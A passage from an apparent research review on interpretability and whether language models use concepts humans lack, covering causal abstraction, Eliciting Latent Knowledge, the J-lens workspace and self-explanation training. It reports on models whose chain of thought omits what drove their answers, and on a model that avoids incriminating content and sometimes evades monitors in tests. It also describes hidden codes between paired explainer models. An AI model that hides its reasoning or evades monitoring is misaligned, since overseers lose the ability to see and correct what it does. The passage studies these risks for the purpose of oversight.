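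where $h$ holds the activations from the original run and $h_s$ those from another run. The swap copies the coordinates for one variable from the other run into the original, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into activations. In most studies, $\phi$ is a rotation or another linear map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, this test accepts almost any algorithm for any network. They assume that the network gives the right answers, that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order. They also assume that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

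If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's output, and set the activations so that the network gives that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. For the lamp, one map could support an algorithm that counts how many switches are on, and another could support one that checks switch 1 first and then counts how many of the others are on. The test could therefore appear to confirm either a coarse variable or a fine one.

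Sutter and colleagues found such maps in experiments. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested finds the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random parameters matched this algorithm on 100% of the interventions, although they couldn't do the task. On Geiger and colleagues' puzzle about two pairs of shapes, the most complex map reached over 80% with a random network.

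Sutter and colleagues also report results that favour defenders of causal abstraction. When the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training, the nonlinear map failed, as expected if it had memorised cases. As a 410-million-parameter Pythia model got better at the task during training, a linear map matched the algorithm better, while the most complex map matched it almost perfectly from the start. So restricting the map and testing it on new cases both help. But the linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task by itself.

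*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. When the map was somewhat more flexible, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, which it doesn't do in English. A stricter map missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

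How often a strict map will miss something depends on how networks store their variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. *Parasite Features* describes growing evidence that models use more than simple linear codes, and cites Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that models represent numbers as a helix. The disagreement is partly about terms, since a helix needs several dimensions but lies in a space that a linear map can find. Linear methods can therefore find a finer variable encoded this way, but for a truly nonlinear code researchers would need a more flexible map and strong evidence that the variable was in the network and not created by the map.

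### Training a reader on human answers

Researchers can also train a second model to answer questions about the activations in ordinary language. LatentQA does this, and is one of several methods Barez and colleagues discuss for putting activations into words. This approach raises a difficulty that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, even though it seems to avoid the naming problem.

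"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the theft, because it affects what happens later, but a person watching the video would still see a diamond. The developers want a tool that reads the AI's activations and answers "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident they know the answer.

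At least two kinds of reader would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the AI represents about the diamond and reports it. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever that person would be right. When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

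The room with the switches shows why more of the same training doesn't help. Suppose people believe that the buzzer sounds whenever a majority of the switches are on. They are right about six of the eight settings, and on those six, a reader that reports the majority gives the same answers as one that reports switch 1. The two readers differ only on 011 and 100. Training can't favour either reader if the developers leave these settings out, and it favours the one that reports the majority, which is wrong, if they include them with the answers that people would give.

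Developers could favour direct translation by penalising complicated or slow readers, since simulating a person seems difficult. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that this could backfire. If the AI's ontology is very different from ours, translating it may take more work than predicting what a person would say. The problem is especially bad for language models because they have to represent people's beliefs to predict what they write, and a reader could easily reuse those representations.

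The outlook is better if Wentworth is right that many human concepts are natural summaries of the world. A capable model would then have something close to "the diamond is in the vault" among its own variables, and direct translation would be short. Developers can also take some answers from instruments, such as a microphone that records the buzzer, instead of from people. Where the instrument is reliable, this removes the model's incentive to repeat a human mistake.

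Even a perfect direct translator answers only the questions that people ask. If nobody thinks of asking about switch 1, it can be completely honest about the lamp, the buzzer and the majority without ever mentioning the variable that would be new to us. (Asking a model to report on itself adds further problems, since the model learned from human text how such reports usually go.)

### What a positive sign would look like

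Better evidence would be a feature that has no name but helps to predict some independent outcome in the world, even for a person who already has every labelled variable.

Suppose a language model reads maintenance reports on water pumps and forecasts which pumps will break down within a month. To test whether an unnamed feature inside the model captures something new, researchers would first build the best predictor they can from everything engineers record, such as age, temperature and vibration. This predictor has to be flexible, because the feature might just be a complicated combination of those variables. If adding the feature improves forecasts for pumps that weren't used to choose it, the feature contains information that the engineers' records leave out.

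The feature should also be causally necessary to the model's forecasts, so deleting it should make them worse, and by more than deleting a random direction of the same size. Even then, the feature might reflect only the writing style of a technician who happens to work on old pumps.

To find a cause in the world, engineers would have to open up and compare pumps that match in every recorded respect but differ in the feature. Suppose they find tiny cracks in a seal, and replacing cracked seals prevents breakdowns. The model would then have separated two conditions that everyone had treated as one. Engineers would soon name the cracks, but this wouldn't count against the discovery.

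Such a result should also pass the checks that earlier methods failed. The feature should appear in SAEs trained from different random starting points, but not in a network with random parameters. An unnamed feature that passed only the SAE's own tests would be a curiosity. The search for markers of Alzheimer's disease linked features to an outcome, but those features reflected a familiar variable.

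### Why finding only human concepts is weak evidence

Suppose researchers search a language model thoroughly and can name everything they find. This is evidence against finer concepts only to the extent that their tools were likely to reveal one if it was there.

Start with even odds that the model has some finer variable. If the tools would find and recognise such a variable only 10% of the time, a search that turns up nothing lowers the probability from 50% to

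$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47\%.$$

If they would find it 90% of the time, the same result lowers the probability to about 9%. The 10% and 90% are illustrative, since nobody has measured this rate for large language models, but several of the weaknesses lower the true rate. SAEs favour common features, describers favour familiar names, and researchers keep the features they can describe. In their survey of the field in 2026, Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods suit the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list the relation between interpretation and truth among the open problems.

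Researchers could estimate how often interpretability tools miss variables by hiding some on purpose. Jerpelea's method of planting a variable in natural-looking text would be a good starting point. One team would choose variables that have no short description in English, then train some models on text with a planted variable and others on text without one. A second team would search the models with its usual tools, without being told which ones were trained on planted variables. The share of planted variables it missed would estimate the miss rate. This estimate would probably be too low, because a variable that experimenters know how to plant may be easier to find than one that a model develops by itself.

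## Would finer reasoning show in what a model writes or reports?

Most current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people can ask them to explain themselves. Anyone can read this text without the probes or sparse autoencoders used to read a model's activations. If a model had to put its reasoning about finer causes into words, we could look for that reasoning in the text. A model that planned with switch 1 would eventually have to write something that stood for switch 1.

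### Why long reasoning ends up on the page

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A calculation with too many sequential steps therefore can't be completed in one pass through the network. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because although it can retrieve activations from earlier positions, a result computed in layer 40 is available only to the layers above 40. Only the token the model has just written passes from the top of the network back to the bottom.

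If a network has $L$ layers, an immediate answer comes after $L$ layers of processing. If the model first writes $n$ other tokens, the answer can come after as many as

$$(n+1)L$$

layers in sequence. Finzi and colleagues' models couldn't predict the cellular automaton rule 30 when they had to give the row 48 steps ahead directly. A model that wrote out every row in between would only have to apply the rule once per cell, and a reader could check each row against the last.

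In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe writing as a model's only way to deliberate for longer than its layers allow. They also point out that this channel is narrow. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the activations at one position consist of thousands of numbers.

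Long reasoning is therefore only partly visible, because a reader sees the results the model carries from one pass to the next but not how the model computed them. Those results don't have to be everyday concepts. A row of 64 cells written as ones and zeros describes the automaton in complete detail, and "110" describes the switches more finely than "most of them are on".

### What can stay off the page

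Many problems need only a few steps, and a model can solve those within a single forward pass. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 without writing anything first, and they found 21, 42 and 49 in its activations at successively later layers. Working out how to sound the buzzer with the lamp dark takes about as many steps. A model could do this in its activations, using a variable for switch 1, and write only the answer.

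A finer variable can also affect long written reasoning without appearing in it. If the model computes the setting of switch 1 from the prompt in its early layers, attention makes that result available to higher layers at every later token. Only results that depend on a long chain of earlier results have to go through the text.

Even the words a model does write may not mean what they seem to. QwQ-32B came to treat "attack" as the action of picking up a block, although the prompt had explained this new meaning. Training on checked outcomes rewards right answers, whether or not the words leading to them keep their usual meanings. If a model wrote "majority" whenever switch 1 was on and then made a correct prediction about the buzzer, a reader would have little reason to suspect that the word had changed its meaning.

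Developers can also change the architecture so that less of the reasoning passes through text. A *looped transformer* runs a block of layers several times in a row, feeding the block's output straight back in as input. If a 60-layer network runs a block of 20 layers four times, each token comes after 120 layers of processing instead of 60, and the intermediate results passed around the loop stay in activations. Researchers call these results *neuralese*. Jeremy Kahn reports in *Fortune* that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power (Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

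According to Kahn, OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues told critics that they had limited its use so that the model's reasoning would stay readable. Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. A model that did nearly all its reasoning in loops could handle long chains of fine distinctions without writing any of them down, but researchers could still look for those distinctions in its activations.

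### How faithful is written reasoning?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it states what actually determined the answer. The simplest test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Chen, Benton and others that models can leave out such a hint. A hint is easy to describe in ordinary words, so the omission isn't a sign that the model lacked a word for what influenced it. The test does show that readers can't assume a chain of thought includes everything important to the answer.

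OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has lower *monitorability* than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its chain of thought is less able to tell what it is doing. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where researchers pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

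OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside text about something else, so it suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument about depth, since a model can leave out only the steps it doesn't need to write. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as describing significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline isn't limited to short outputs.

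OpenAI made these measurements on its own model and says they come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It isn't clear whether the loops contributed to the decline. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. According to Gizmodo, he and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

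Lower monitorability is only indirect evidence about confinement, because a model that leaves something out of its chain of thought may still be reasoning about it in ordinary concepts. The results do weaken the inference that a model has only human concepts because its chain of thought is full of them.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

A model's activations can represent words that it could output but doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such words in several Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which holds that the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems and makes a small selection of information available to all of them. People can report this selection and reason with it. The researchers asked whether anything in language models plays a similar role, and took no position on whether the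 models have experiences.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects what the model says from that point on. For layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, produces a ranked list of words.

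An activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one passage. Averaging removes these effects and leaves a general disposition to say the word if the occasion arises. Each token in the vocabulary has one direction per layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, the *J-space*.

An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and treats every layer as if it encoded information the same way as the last one. It finds many of the same words, but its output becomes unreadable in earlier layers where the J-lens still works. The J-lens's lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mostly give the next token.

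In between, the lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model reads "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider". When it reads the amino-acid letters of a fluorescent protein, the list includes words for what the protein does. In the protein example, the model turns very detailed data into a familiar category, but we can't tell from the list whether it also distinguishes that protein from others in the category.

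### From a spider to an ant

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

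A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Country swaps worked most often, in 42 of 48 cases, while number-word swaps never worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the words for them.

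To test whether other representations of the same concept worked as well as these directions, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each middle step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then divided this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials, so most of its effect had come through the J-space.

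The same was true of the model's reports. In one experiment, researchers told the model they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning", the model named the word in most trials. When they added the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-space, the model rarely reported it, even at several times the strength. A model asked about its internal state may therefore describe mainly what it already has words for.

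### The processing outside the words

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a model's activations in any layer, though share of variance measures a signal's size rather than its importance. Excluding features that simply produce the next token, at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features line up with the J-space. Features outside it mostly track details of syntax and layout, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

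Some of this outside processing is quite precise, such as the character count Claude uses to break lines. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of wrapped text, almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. So the model represents the count in both cases, but the count enters the J-space only when the model has to report it or use it in another task.

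Similarly, after a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Under the heaviest ablation, it failed almost every question that required an unspoken middle step, and it translated and summarised worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. The ablation hurt its performance on mathematics problems much less if it could write out its working. This is some of the better evidence that models use a chain of thought to reach their answers, because the written steps seem to replace what the model would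 otherwise have to hold in its J-space.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other, switching sharply between them as the proportions changed. The model therefore coarse-grains internally, mapping many different mixtures to one of two named countries. But no text contains a country that is 40% France, so training had never rewarded the model for keeping the proportions. A graded difference might well survive if it affected the words that followed.

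The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the models they studied, but others have begun to check the results. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory call the finding a landmark, but caution that the roughly 25 directions active at a time may be facets of a single idea. Gurnee and colleagues' test with lists of unrelated words supports this, because only about six of the words were present at once. The same collection includes Neel Nanda's partial replication on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a page of code and explanation, reproduces a small example.

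### Content that has no word

Suppose a model tracks a finer cause for which no word exists. It might use this variable only to predict the next token automatically, as it uses the character count. The model would not reason with the variable, because the variable would never reach the processes that combine one fact with another. In that case, having no word for the cause would be a handicap.

The study doesn't establish this, however, because nearly everything the researchers tested has a name. They began with the directions for words and showed that these matter for reasoning. They also showed that the rest of the representation of "China" has little effect of its own, but China is a concept the model can easily name. A variable without a name might have its own direction in the same shared space, and the J-lens would not list it. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens captures the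 workspace only partly. In some layers, the next layer amplifies the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space even more than it amplifies the lens's own directions, which they take as a sign that single tokens are an imperfect fit.

Some concepts also have no single token but can be described with several. "Prompt injection" shows up in the lists as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put the two together. The position of switch 1 might show up as "switch", "first" and "on". But a list doesn't record how its words are related, so the same three words could mean that switch 1 is on or that the first person to arrive turned on switch 3. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. These could be noise, or they could contain concepts that nobody recognises.

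Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the special role of words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so keeping intermediate results in a form close to tokens is convenient. Its inputs are also mostly tokens. The researchers predict that a model that can also generate images might develop a visual part of its workspace. By the same reasoning, a model that controls a chemical plant through valve settings might come to reason partly in directions that correspond to valve settings, and these need not match any concept an engineer would use.

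Training a model to talk about something can change how it reasons even when it isn't asked to talk about it. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that discussed ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for reflection. On a test of whether it would admit to a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the most dishonest. Removing the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. If this also works for newly invented words, naming a distinction that a model already uses automatically might let the model reason with it. Nobody has tried this with a variable that people had no word for.

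### Training models to explain themselves

Models don't explain their own processing well by default, as with Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. To train models to explain themselves better, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer three kinds of question about the original: what a given feature responds to, how the output would change if someone replaced certain activations, and how an answer would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt. For the first two kinds, they inserted the relevant activation vector into the copy's input, as if it were a word.

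The researchers had reference answers for each kind of question. For sparse autoencoder features, they used existing descriptions. For the activation swaps and the hints, they made the swaps and removed the hints to see what happened. They then compared the trained copy with an untrained copy and with a different model trained on the same task.

| Question | Trained copy | Different trained model | Untrained copy |
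|---|---|---|---|
| What does this feature respond to? (similarity to the existing description, out of 100) | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| What happens if these activations change? (exactly right) | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| What happens without the hint? (exactly right) | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the model studied in the first row and Qwen3-8B in the other two, and each served as the "different" model for the other. The trained copies did best on all three tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has *privileged access* to its own internals. For describing features, this seems to depend mostly on the two models encoding information in similar ways. The earlier Llama-3-8B described the newer model's features as well as the newer model's own copy did. A much larger Llama model's score rose from 64 to 74 after the researchers gave it a good starting translation between its activations and the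 smaller model's. So the advantage looks more like being able to read the activations without translation than like introspection in the everyday sense.

The copy reached at least 71% of its final performance on every measure of feature description after training on less than 1% of the available features. Describing the millions of features in a large model would therefore take far fewer resources.

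### The nearest familiar word

An explainer that answers in human language may translate a finer distinction into the closest familiar concept. The first of Li and colleagues' tests can't detect this, because it scores answers against existing labels. If a feature tracks switch 1 but its label is "most of the switches are on", an explainer gets full marks for repeating the label and loses marks for writing "switch 1 is on". Li and colleagues found that the labels contain errors, and by one measure their trained explainer predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did. But training on labels for familiar concepts still encourages an explainer to answer with familiar concepts.

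The problem is what the training rewards, not English, which can express "switch 1 is on" and even a weighted sum of 200 measurements. The tests with changed activations and missing hints are better in this respect, because the model's actual behaviour supplies the correct answer. But, as with the readers in Eliciting Latent Knowledge, these tests won't expose an explainer that reasons only about majorities unless they include 011 or 100, where switch 1 differs from the majority.

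Later methods drop the labels. A *natural-language autoencoder* trains one model to describe an activation vector in text and a second to rebuild the vector from the text alone. This puts some pressure on the description to preserve fine distinctions. Suppose two activation vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equally common and receive the same description. The second model can then do no better than guess the point halfway between them, with a squared error of

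$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert a_1 - a_2\rVert^2.$$

A description that separates them removes this error. But training may fail to capture a small difference, as with sparse autoencoders, even if that difference determines whether the buzzer sounds.

Because the two models are trained together, they can also develop a code that nobody intended. The first could write "majority" for one vector and "the majority" for the other, and the second could learn what the extra word means. The text would then carry the finer distinction, but a reader would see only the familiar concept. Gurnee and colleagues warn more generally that such a pair may produce statements that have no basis in the activations but that the second model has learned to use.

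Their own version, the *oracle lens*, limits this. They first trained the model that turns phrases into activation directions, using passages where the model being studied was about to say a given phrase. They then kept it fixed while training the other model to choose phrases. When Haiku 4.5 read a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug far better than a list of single words could. Training this way reduces accuracy, and the chosen phrases account for an average of 31% of the variation in the activations, after a correction that puts directions of different sizes on a similar scale. The other 69% may be automatic processing unrelated to words, or may include distinctions that no short phrase captures.

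A simpler extension, the *template lens*, gives a direction to each of about 12,700 common words, including those that take several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 126 questions whose unspoken middle step they knew, such as "photosynthesis". The J-lens did worse on words with more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. This is a fair test against known answers, but every answer is on a word list that the researchers drew up in advance.

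Researchers could test an explainer on a distinction without a name by asking it for predictions instead of descriptions. They would give it the activations for several switch settings, including some that people would normally describe in the same way, and ask whether the model will predict that the buzzer sounds in each case. If the explainer's answers for 110 and 011 differed in the same way as the model's, it would have preserved the distinction, even if it described both settings as "most of the switches are on".
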